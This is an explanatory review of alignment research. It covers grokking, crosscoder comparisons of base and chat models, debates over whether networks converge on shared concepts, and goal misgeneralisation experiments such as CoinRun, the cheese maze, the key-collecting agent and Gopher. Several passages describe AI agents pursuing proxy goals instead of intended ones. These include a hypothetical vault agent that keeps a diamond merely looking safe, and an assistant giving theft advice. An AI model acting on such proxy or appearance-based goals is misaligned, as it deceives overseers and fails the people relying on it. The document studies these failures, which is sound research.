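The clearest known case of a network replacing one internal scheme with another comes from a much simpler task, modular addition. Numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so on a seven-hour clock 5 + 4 = 2. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses a 97-hour clock, which gives 9,409 possible addition problems. The network trains on 1,882 of them and has to work out the other 7,527.

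In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on such tasks quickly got every training sum right but almost all the test sums wrong. Much later, the networks abruptly began to get the test sums right too. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay by dividing the time taken to master the test sums by the time taken to master the training sums.

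A network can pass the training sums with a lookup table, which stores an answer for each pair and is useless for pairs it hasn't seen. It can also treat each number as an angle. With seven hours, 5 is 257.1° and 4 is 205.7°. They add up to 462.9°, which is the same position as 102.9°, the angle for 2. For *p* hours, a network can score each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* by

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

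where each *k* is the speed of one hand of the clock. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. With 97 hours and a single slow hand (*k* = 1), the next-best answer scores only 0.002 less, so the network could easily confuse the two. Adding a hand that turns 30 times as fast widens the narrowest margin to 0.12.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a network of this kind that had been trained to add hours on a 113-hour clock. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, they removed the parts responsible for the general method to measure how well the network did from memory alone. Tracking both strategies through training showed that the general method grew gradually alongside the memorised answers, which the network later discarded. The sudden jump in test accuracy came at the end of this slow change. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular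 Addition* (2026) explains the change as a competition between reducing errors and weight decay, a standard part of training that pushes every weight towards zero. The network memorises first, and weight decay then removes the leftover noise in two further stages until a few clean frequencies remain.

Training accuracy can't reveal the change, because it stays at 100% while the network replaces the lookup table with angles. This is replacement in the strict sense, since nothing in the new scheme corresponds to an individual entry in the table. A tool that read the stored answer for a particular pair would therefore no longer work.

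*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that networks trained with different rules learned the same periodic computation, but some concentrated it in a few units while others spread it over nearly all of them. Redistributing the computation in a network that had already learned the task did not affect test accuracy. A network's wiring can therefore change greatly without a change in its concepts.

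It is uncertain how often anything like this happens in a large language model. The delay depends on a small training set, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* notes that the delay disappears when the network is trained on a larger share of the sums.

### What post-training adds

Post-training turns a text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Following earlier work, they classified each crosscoder feature by the lengths of its two directions:

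$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

Δ is 0.5 when a feature's directions in the two models are equally long, and 1 when the feature has no direction in the base model. The researchers called a feature shared if Δ was between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if Δ was at least 0.9, meaning its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, but most were artefacts of how the crosscoder was trained, for two reasons.

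- In complete shrinkage, the base model has the concept but uses it weakly. The standard crosscoder pays a penalty for the length of every direction, so it can do better by cutting the base direction to zero and accepting a small error.
- In latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes the same concept with one feature in the chat model and with others in the base model. In some cases it had simply listed a concept twice, as a chat-only and a base-only feature with identical directions.

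To detect both, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activity, since a truly new feature should explain almost none of it. They also trained a second crosscoder, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising length. It classed far fewer features as chat-only, and most of those passed the test.

The surviving features make sense for an assistant. One fires when a user asks about the model's own experiences, another when the user states something false, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request. These features are the closest these studies come to identifying values, though a feature that detects a harmful request does not by itself show what the model favours.

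The researchers also added features from the chat model to the base model's activity and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Of the 3,176 features that scored highest in the second crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens of an answer, and the bottom half closed 6%. Adding every feature closed only 78% of the gap for those tokens and 59% for whole answers. The activity that the crosscoder failed to rebuild had at least as much effect over whole answers, so the features miss much of what post-training changed.

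The text used to train a crosscoder also affects which features it finds. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the special markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* left out Gemma's official markers because they often disrupted the base model, but it suggests that some chat features may fire more often on such markers. A crosscoder trained without them could miss many chat-only features.

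### Refined, replaced or added?

The evidence suggests that after the first few per cent of training, networks mostly add concepts and gradually adjust the ones they have. New and more general features keep forming, many older ones persist, and some lose their influence. Wholesale replacement is well established only in small networks that grok. It may also occur at the very start of language-model training, when feature directions turn almost at right angles. Post-training seems to add a modest number of concepts to the many already present. Minder and colleagues caution that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to fire on different inputs.

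That limitation makes refinement especially hard to count. Suppose a network has one feature for carbon and later splits it evenly into carbon-12 and carbon-14. With a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, each new feature would fire on half the old one's inputs, so its correlation with the old one would be about 0.7. One-to-one matching would pair the old feature with one of the new ones and record the other as a birth. A crosscoder could use two features from the start, with the same direction at the early checkpoint and different directions later. Anyone who looked only at the lengths of these feature vectors would wrongly conclude that the network had always distinguished the isotopes.

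Ge and colleagues checked for errors of this general kind by training probes to detect each feature separately at each checkpoint. Probes did better on features with longer directions, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and probe error. Length is therefore a fair guide for most features, but the average could hide a minority of split concepts.

These results also come from models that are small by current standards, mostly from the Pythia family and none larger than about 7 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues point out that many leading open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, were released without intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers cannot repeat the work on them.

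## Do more capable networks converge on shared, human-like concepts?

If all capable networks arrived at the same concepts, a goal written in terms of one model's concepts would carry over to its successor, even if individual features came and went during training. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a network that learned enough from either would end up with the same model of that world.

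### The original evidence

Researchers cannot compare the activity of two networks unit by unit, because networks rarely have the same number of units, and vision models and language models take different kinds of input. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network represents as similar. They gave vision models photographs from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. If a vision model represents a photograph of a harbour and one of a lighthouse as similar, a language model with the same concepts should represent their captions as similar too.

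Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a varied set of visual tasks represented photographs more similarly to one another than weaker models did. Language models that predicted text better matched the vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar. Language models with a closer match to DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, also scored higher on tests of common sense and mathematics.

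But the agreement was low. The best score was 0.16, where 1 would mean that every item has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. With ten neighbours per item, a score of 0.16 means that fewer than two were shared on average. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

Earlier experiments had joined parts of different networks. Lenc and Vedaldi connected the first layers of one vision model to the later layers of another through a simple learned conversion, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Moschella and colleagues got the first part of an English text model to work with the last part of a French one without training any conversion.

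Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons why networks might converge. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that can handle every task. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may grow with network size.

They also proved that convergence would occur in an idealised world. This world is a series of discrete events, and every possible picture or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity that it assigns to two observations *a* and *b* becomes

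$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of finding both within a short period and *c* is a constant. Two events that occur together eight times as often as chance would predict get a similarity of log 8, or about 2.1, plus the constant. Pictures match events one to one, and so do sentences, so the probabilities are the same for both. Networks trained on either therefore learn the same similarities.

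Huh and colleagues accept that two networks cannot converge completely if their data contain different information. Captions, for example, leave out most of what a picture shows, and a picture probably cannot express a belief in free speech. Consistent with their argument, more detailed captions brought the language models closer to the vision models. Huh and colleagues also expected no convergence between narrow systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane.

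### Neighbours and distances

Much of the later dispute is about how to measure similarity. Neighbour overlap, the measure behind the score of 0.16, finds the *k* nearest neighbours of each item in both networks and averages the fraction they have in common. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all the distances at once. It takes a table of how similar each network makes every pair of items, subtracts the row and column averages, and measures how well the two tables match:

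$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar{K}_A, \bar{K}_B \rangle}{\|\bar{K}_A\|\,\|\bar{K}_B\|}$$

To see how the measures differ, suppose three networks each represent five items, with one number per item. CKA between two networks is then the squared correlation between their numbers.

| Item | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Horse | 3 | 20 | 1 |
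| Car | 20 | −2 | 20 |
| Bus | 21 | −3 | 21 |
| Neighbour overlap with A (*k* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| CKA with A | 1 | 0.21 | 0.98 |

Each item has the same nearest neighbour in network A as in network B. The nearest neighbour of both the cat and the horse is the dog, and the car and the bus are each other's. But B places the horse far from everything else and the vehicles close to the cat, so its CKA with A is low. Network C has a high CKA with A because both place the animals far from the vehicles. But C arranges the animals differently, so the cat's nearest neighbour is the horse rather than the dog.

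Both measures can also give a positive score to networks that have nothing in common. If someone shuffled the items in one network at random, the average neighbour overlap would be *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items, or 0.25 here. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the corresponding average for CKA:

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A\, d_B}}{n - 1}$$

Each *d* is the effective number of dimensions over which a network spreads the items. With one dimension each, the average is again 0.25, but it rises as the networks use more dimensions. Four dimensions are enough to place all five items at equal distances. If both networks did this, their CKA would be exactly 1 no matter how the items were shuffled.

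### Does agreement really grow with capability?

More capable networks tend to be wider, so their CKA could rise even if their concepts did not become more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified this problem in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, along with another caused by depth. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they usually try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have many more chances to score high by luck.

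Their correction pairs each photograph with a random caption, repeats the whole search over layers, and does this many times. The threshold *τ* is the score that only about 5% of these random pairings exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

For example, a small model with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gets an adjusted score of 0.20. A larger model with a raw score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65 gets 0.14, so the adjusted score falls even though the raw score rises.

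Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 photographs and captions as the original study. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlations for other measures based on all the distances fell similarly. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, but the networks did not agree on the distances even among close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on an overall arrangement, and named this view after Aristotle.

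*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with CKA. It found that training lowered the CKA between language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612. An untrained network has learned no concepts, so much of its similarity to others must come from their common design.

Neighbour overlap can overstate how similar two networks are when the collection is small. Among only 1,024 pictures, a photograph's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, and two networks may choose the same neighbour only because there is nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original items but looked for their neighbours in larger collections of up to 15 million. The overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001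 for the single nearest. With millions of pictures, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car seen from the same angle, while the language model might match its caption to that of another car of the same make.

In the same test, the overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, remained stable. Overlap between vision and language models also persisted when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of its size. This suggests that the two kinds of model agree about broad categories but organise the items within a category differently. Better language models and richer captions did not eliminate the difference, and the rise in agreement levelled off with recent models. Koepke and colleagues also cite experiments in which networks behaved compatibly although their representations did not match, which weakens the evidence for convergence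 from joining networks together.

Shi and colleagues argue that at least part of the collapse comes from a change of scale, because the ten nearest items out of millions lie much closer than the ten nearest out of a thousand. They measured how fast overlap falls as a collection of photographs and captions grows. Each doubling of the collection reduced overlap by about a third for a typical vision–language pair and by about 14% for a pair of vision models. For pairs of small language models that differed only in their random starting weights, the reduction was less than 1%. The change of scale is real, but these figures still support the view that vision and language models agree only coarsely, because networks that agreed at every level of detail would lose no overlap as the collection grew.

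### Can the correction hide real convergence?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore uses a global measure that ignores distances. It links all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of connections, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two networks share. In the toy example, network A's tree runs from cat to dog to horse to car to bus. Network B has three of the same four links, but joins the car to the cat instead of the horse.

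On the same 204 pairs, calibrated tree overlap rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did, and the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.968. You and colleagues then rescaled each network's distances and weighted each common neighbour or link by how closely its length matched in the two networks. A parameter *τ* (unrelated to the threshold above) sets how strict the comparison is.

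| *τ* | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | under 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter weight necessarily lowers the scores, so the drop proves little. More importantly, the rise in scores with capability also flattened for both neighbours and trees. You et al. concluded that networks converge much more on relations between items, both near and far, than on distances.

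Overlap between two models' minimum spanning trees mostly repeats the result for nearest neighbours, so it is weaker evidence of shared far relations than it appears. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree links every item to its nearest neighbour. In the toy example, all three links that A and B share join nearest neighbours, and A and B differ only in the link between animals and vehicles. Shi and colleagues found that on real vision–language pairs, about 88% of the shared links join nearest neighbours. They found that the remaining links matched more often than chance, but could not establish that these matches were more common in larger models.

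Shi and colleagues also re-examined why the correction removes the CKA trend. The correction repeats the search over layers with shuffled captions, and the highest chance scores set the threshold. Those scores come from the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers with the best real match. Suppose two layers have a CKA of 0.70, where chance would typically give them 0.20. If another pair of layers reaches 0.65 by chance, the correction compares 0.70 with 0.65 and removes most of a real similarity.

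They measured how closely CKA followed size in four families of language models, where 1 is a perfect rise and −1 a perfect fall.

| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

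The trend disappeared or reversed in the families where the highest chance score grew at least as fast as CKA. In Pythia, CKA grew faster than the highest chance score, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers, or only the last ones, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

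This is a fair criticism of the correction, but weak evidence for global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers separately before choosing the highest score should have avoided the problem described above, but it also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The results also depended on trimming extreme values from the networks' activity before comparing it, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without trimming, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layers reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap, so even the trend in neighbours is less secure than the earlier studies suggest.

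The best-supported conclusion is that capable vision and language models agree on broad categories. A goal about a broad category, such as keeping animals out of a vault, would therefore translate between them more easily than one that depends on distinctions within a category. Ontological shifts often involve these finer distinctions, such as the one between carbon-12 and carbon-14.

### Are the shared concepts human ones?

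Networks could agree with one another and still have concepts unlike ours, but their representations of colour resemble human perception. Abdou and colleagues found that language models trained only on text represent colours in an arrangement close to the one people perceive, and that larger models come closer. Huh and colleagues obtained roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in photographs.

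Text is a poorer guide to other senses. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. Both models matched people well on aspects of meaning that do not involve the senses or movement, but less well on those that do. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with additional training on images, which also seemed to help with touch. These models are now old, but the result fits the idea that two systems agree only about information that both receive.

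Developers may be able to deliberately bring a model's concepts closer to human ones. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) pursues this for vision models. Abstraction levels matter because a Dalmatian is also a dog and an animal, and a model could group animals as people do while grouping dogs differently.

Another line of research compares networks with brains. Volunteers read or listen to a story in a brain scanner, and a language model processes the same story. Researchers then fit a linear formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's activity. The model's brain score is the correlation between the predicted and real brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies and concluded that, on the whole, larger and more capable models are more brain-like. In a study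 by Antonello and colleagues, each doubling of model size raised the score by about the same amount.

The same doubt about width applies here. A wider network supplies more numbers to the formula, which can improve its predictions whatever those numbers represent. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, and counted only what training added. By that measure, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed, and the contribution of training may have decreased with size. Width does not fully explain the advantage, though, because Antonello and colleagues found that widening a model without improving its performance could lower its score.

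Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly as many as a child might encounter, were already nearly as brain-like as models trained on billions. Further training made them better at predicting text but no more brain-like. Conversely, Aw and Toneva found that training models to summarise stories made them more brain-like without improving their text prediction. López-Cardona and colleagues still read the evidence as support for convergence, though they acknowledge that neither size nor predictive ability fully explains it. The studies by Lin and Hosseini suggest, more narrowly, that models become more human-like up to a point, after which greater capability does not necessarily take them further.

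Any resemblance to people may also come from how AI systems are built and trained rather than from the structure of reality. Stakenborg pointed to human training data, and Huh and colleagues note that AI researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, and that most systems run on the same kinds of hardware. Testing whether the structure of reality is responsible would require a capable system that learned without human examples.

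### Concepts that people did not have

AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from the network. They gave four of the world's top grandmasters chess positions illustrating each concept, and all four became better at solving them. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that goes beyond what humans already know, but that people can learn it.

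The result is encouraging for anyone hoping to understand AI concepts that go beyond human ones, but the study involved only four people, all of them grandmasters. A grandmaster who finds the right moves may have reasoned differently from AlphaZero, just as a reporter in the SmartVault can give correct answers without translating the predictor's concepts. The study also tested only concepts that researchers had managed to extract, so it does not show that people could learn the rest.

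Translation is also easier in chess than it would be in other domains. AlphaZero and the grandmasters use the same pieces, squares and legal moves, so differences in how they evaluate a position can be traced to features of the same board. AlphaZero's new concepts also did not put its goal at risk, because checkmate is a fact about the board that stays the same however the program represents it. The diamond maximiser's goal was at risk because its discoveries concerned the things that the goal mentioned.

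### What convergence would mean for values

If networks did converge on human-like concepts, specifying a goal would become easier. Huh and colleagues expect that a simple function could translate between two networks with similar representations. A direct translator can be simpler than a human simulator only if its translation formulas are short, so convergence would give developers more reason to hope they could train an honest reporter. A tool that detects a concept in one model might also need only a small adjustment to work in the next.

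But even a perfect similarity score would not show that two networks' representations have the same meaning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent anything that looks like a dog. The pattern of activity is the same under either interpretation. Landau and Keren argue that what the state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, which similarity scores do not measure. In the SmartVault, for example, a state that tracks the diamond and one that tracks what the camera shows could match perfectly on ordinary videos.

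Sharing a concept also doesn't determine whether a system favours the thing it represents. A system with a concept of living animals can try to maximise the number of them in a building, minimise it, or do neither. A chess program trained to lose as quickly as possible would need to know as much about its king's safety as one trained to win. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that language models represent their inputs in similar ways but reason differently. It compares them to mammals, whose early visual areas are alike across species while the areas used for planning and deciding differ greatly.

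Similarity scores can miss a complete reversal of values even if researchers apply them to the part of a network that encodes its preferences. Suppose the numbers for network A in the toy example are scores for how much it favours each item, so that it ranks the bus highest and the cat lowest. Another network has the same numbers with the opposite sign, so it ranks the cat highest and the bus lowest. The distances between items are the same in both networks, so their neighbour overlap and CKA are both 1.

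Convergence on an accurate model of the world would also make unwanted goals easier to express. If capable networks all acquired the concept of a safe diamond, they would probably all acquire the concept of a diamond that looks safe to its owners, and training could produce a goal based on either concept.

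## Why can abilities generalise when the learned goal does not?

A network that learned to keep the diamond looking safe, instead of keeping it safe, would earn full reward in training as long as nobody tampered with the camera. It would operate the vault just as well as a network that had learned the intended goal, and its mistake would show only when the two goals required different actions. This would be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

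### Neither a wrong reward nor incompetence

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In this failure, the agent acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward there, because it behaves as if it were maximising something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it for any learning system. It adds the condition that a better prompt or a little more training would be enough for the system to achieve the intended goal in the new environment.

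One of their examples shows how this failure differs from incompetence. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a second player often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is incompetence. When they replaced the second player with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, although it could see its own past rewards.

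A wrongly specified reward gives the agent a high score for doing something its designers dislike, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the agent scores badly on the same reward that trained it. The two faults can be hard to tell apart after the fact. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative from harmless questions, where being informative was always right. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured the advice. Both faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

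Both definitions concern behaviour, and neither requires the system to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test of whether a path looks more like that of an agent pursuing a reward or one following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent. It gave about 7% for a policy that got stuck.

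### The coin, the cheese and the keys

The first experiments used games adapted from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically so that agents cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end in training. When they moved it to random places, the agent still got through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

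They then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in a small share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares helped more. The agent trained without such levels still picked up the coin slightly more often than an agent that could not see it would have. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), also found that its standard agent beat a baseline, by 3.63 percentage points, and suggests that skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

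In the first maze experiment, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Mice trained with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner also relied on location, unless the region was quite large. In a second maze, location did not help the agent find its goal. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

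The third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it saw did well. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

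The CoinRun agent's actor, which chooses its moves, and its critic, which forecasts future reward, learned different proxies. The critic's forecast was highest at the end wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, leaving the spot where the critic's forecast was highest. The value function examined in Crafter is a critic of this kind, so the goal inferred from an agent's value function may not be the one its behaviour follows.

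Shah and colleagues found a similar failure, this time without reinforcement learning, in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten example dialogues in which the model evaluated an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3, by first asking the user for their values. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. Given "6 + 2", which has none, it tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering correctly. Every example had included at least one question, and the written instruction to answer once all values were known did not override this pattern.

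### Why the proxy wins

In any CoinRun level, an agent that misjudges a jump or a monster's path loses the coin, so training keeps correcting its skills across thousands of different layouts. An agent that pursues the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin loses no reward in any of them. Skill generalises because the training levels vary in ways that test skill, but they don't determine which goal the agent learns.

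Langosco and colleagues name two conditions under which abilities can generalise when the learned goal does not. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Almost every realistic task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mainly on which goal is easier for the network to learn. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often, as with collecting keys rather than opening chests. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced creatures that care about food and love.

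An agent can learn a proxy goal even if the training data contain enough information to rule it out. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so an agent could do well by always preferring shields. In 200-step episodes, this agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included quiet periods, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

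In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) measured how much the ease of detecting a feature affects what a model learns. They rewarded GPT-2, a small early language model, for continuing a film review positively if a target feature was present and negatively if it wasn't. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the word "review" appeared before the rating whenever the target was present. They measured how easily the model could detect each feature by training a probe and counting the bits needed to describe the labels, with fewer bits indicating an easier feature.

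When the target and misleading features always occurred together in training, the model tended to rely on whichever was easier. Cruz and colleagues then added counterexamples, which were prompts with only the misleading feature. With the easiest target, the model handled such prompts well without any counterexamples in training, while three harder targets required them to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data. Results were mixed for prompts with only the target feature, and in the hardest task a high share of counterexamples seemed to teach the model to write negatively whatever the prompt. The researchers left out runs in which training had failed, and tested one misleading feature at a time.

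Reward can also magnify a preference the model already has. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" correctly answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The model began as an even mixture of the two. Rewarding correct answers to questions labelled A made it answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model still had the knowledge it needed to answer those labelled B.

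They also analysed an idealised mixture in which the characters stay fixed and training changes only their shares. Suppose policies *i* and *j* both earn the highest possible reward, *r*\*, while the mixture as a whole earns an average of *r̄*. Their shares *w* then change so that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar{r})$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever *i* starts with the larger share and the average reward is below the maximum, so *i*'s lead grows even though it earns no more reward than *j*. In an invented example, the intended goal starts with a share of 0.2, a proxy with 0.4 and a policy that always fails with 0.4. By the time training has cut the failing policy's share to 0.01, the ratio of the proxy's share to the intended goal's has risen from 2 to about 8. Real training changes the policies as well as their shares, so this is only a sketch of how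 a small initial bias could determine which goal is learned.

### How this differs from an ontological shift

In CoinRun, the training data did not distinguish the coin from other possible goals. The levels changed between training and testing, but the agent's network did not, so its concepts stayed the same. In an ontological shift, the goal may refer to the right thing at first, and then the concept it depends on changes.

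The practical remedies also differ. Langosco and colleagues knew about both the coin and the right-hand end of the level, so they could move the coin and could have listed the rival goals before training. Nobody could have shown an agent which isotopes to count if it had no concept of an isotope. Even if its training had included diamonds made of carbon-14, it could not have represented how they differed from other diamonds.

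An ontological shift can still create the same kind of ambiguity. Once an agent learns about isotopes, its past diamonds may fit more than one definition of carbon, just as the CoinRun agent's successes fitted both "coin" and "right-hand end". If the agent chooses whichever concept is easier to use, the evidence on proxies gives some idea of which it might choose. But none of these experiments changed an agent's concepts and then observed its goal, so they are not direct evidence about ontological shifts.

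### Average reward and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal account of when rare counterexamples are enough. A level *θ* is one particular layout of the game. *V*(π; *θ*) is the reward that policy π can expect there under the true goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy for that level:

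$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A level separates the two goals if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the optimum for the true goal by more than a fixed amount, *C*. In all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The share of separating levels is *α* in training and *β* in deployment.

Ordinary training maximises the average reward over the training levels. No real training run finds the exact maximum, so suppose it stops at some policy within a tolerance *ε* of it. The first theorem says that if *α* is no larger than *ε*, one of the policies that training might stop at pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best policy there by more than *βC* on average. The alternative is to choose the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

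$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ G(\pi;\theta)$$

The second theorem shows that any policy within *ε* of this minimum is within *ε* of the best policy on every mixture of levels. This holds because the policy can observe which level it is in, so an ideal policy would have no regret on any level, and one within *ε* of ideal has regret of at most *ε* on each.

Suppose that the proxy and the true goal require different behaviour in 1% of training levels, that pursuing the proxy loses 1 point in each of those levels, and that the tolerance is 0.05. One policy pursues the proxy flawlessly, while another pursues the true goal imperfectly and loses 0.04 points on every level.

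| Policy | Average loss in training | Average loss if 90% of levels separate the goals | Worst loss on any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the proxy flawlessly | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Pursues the true goal clumsily | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

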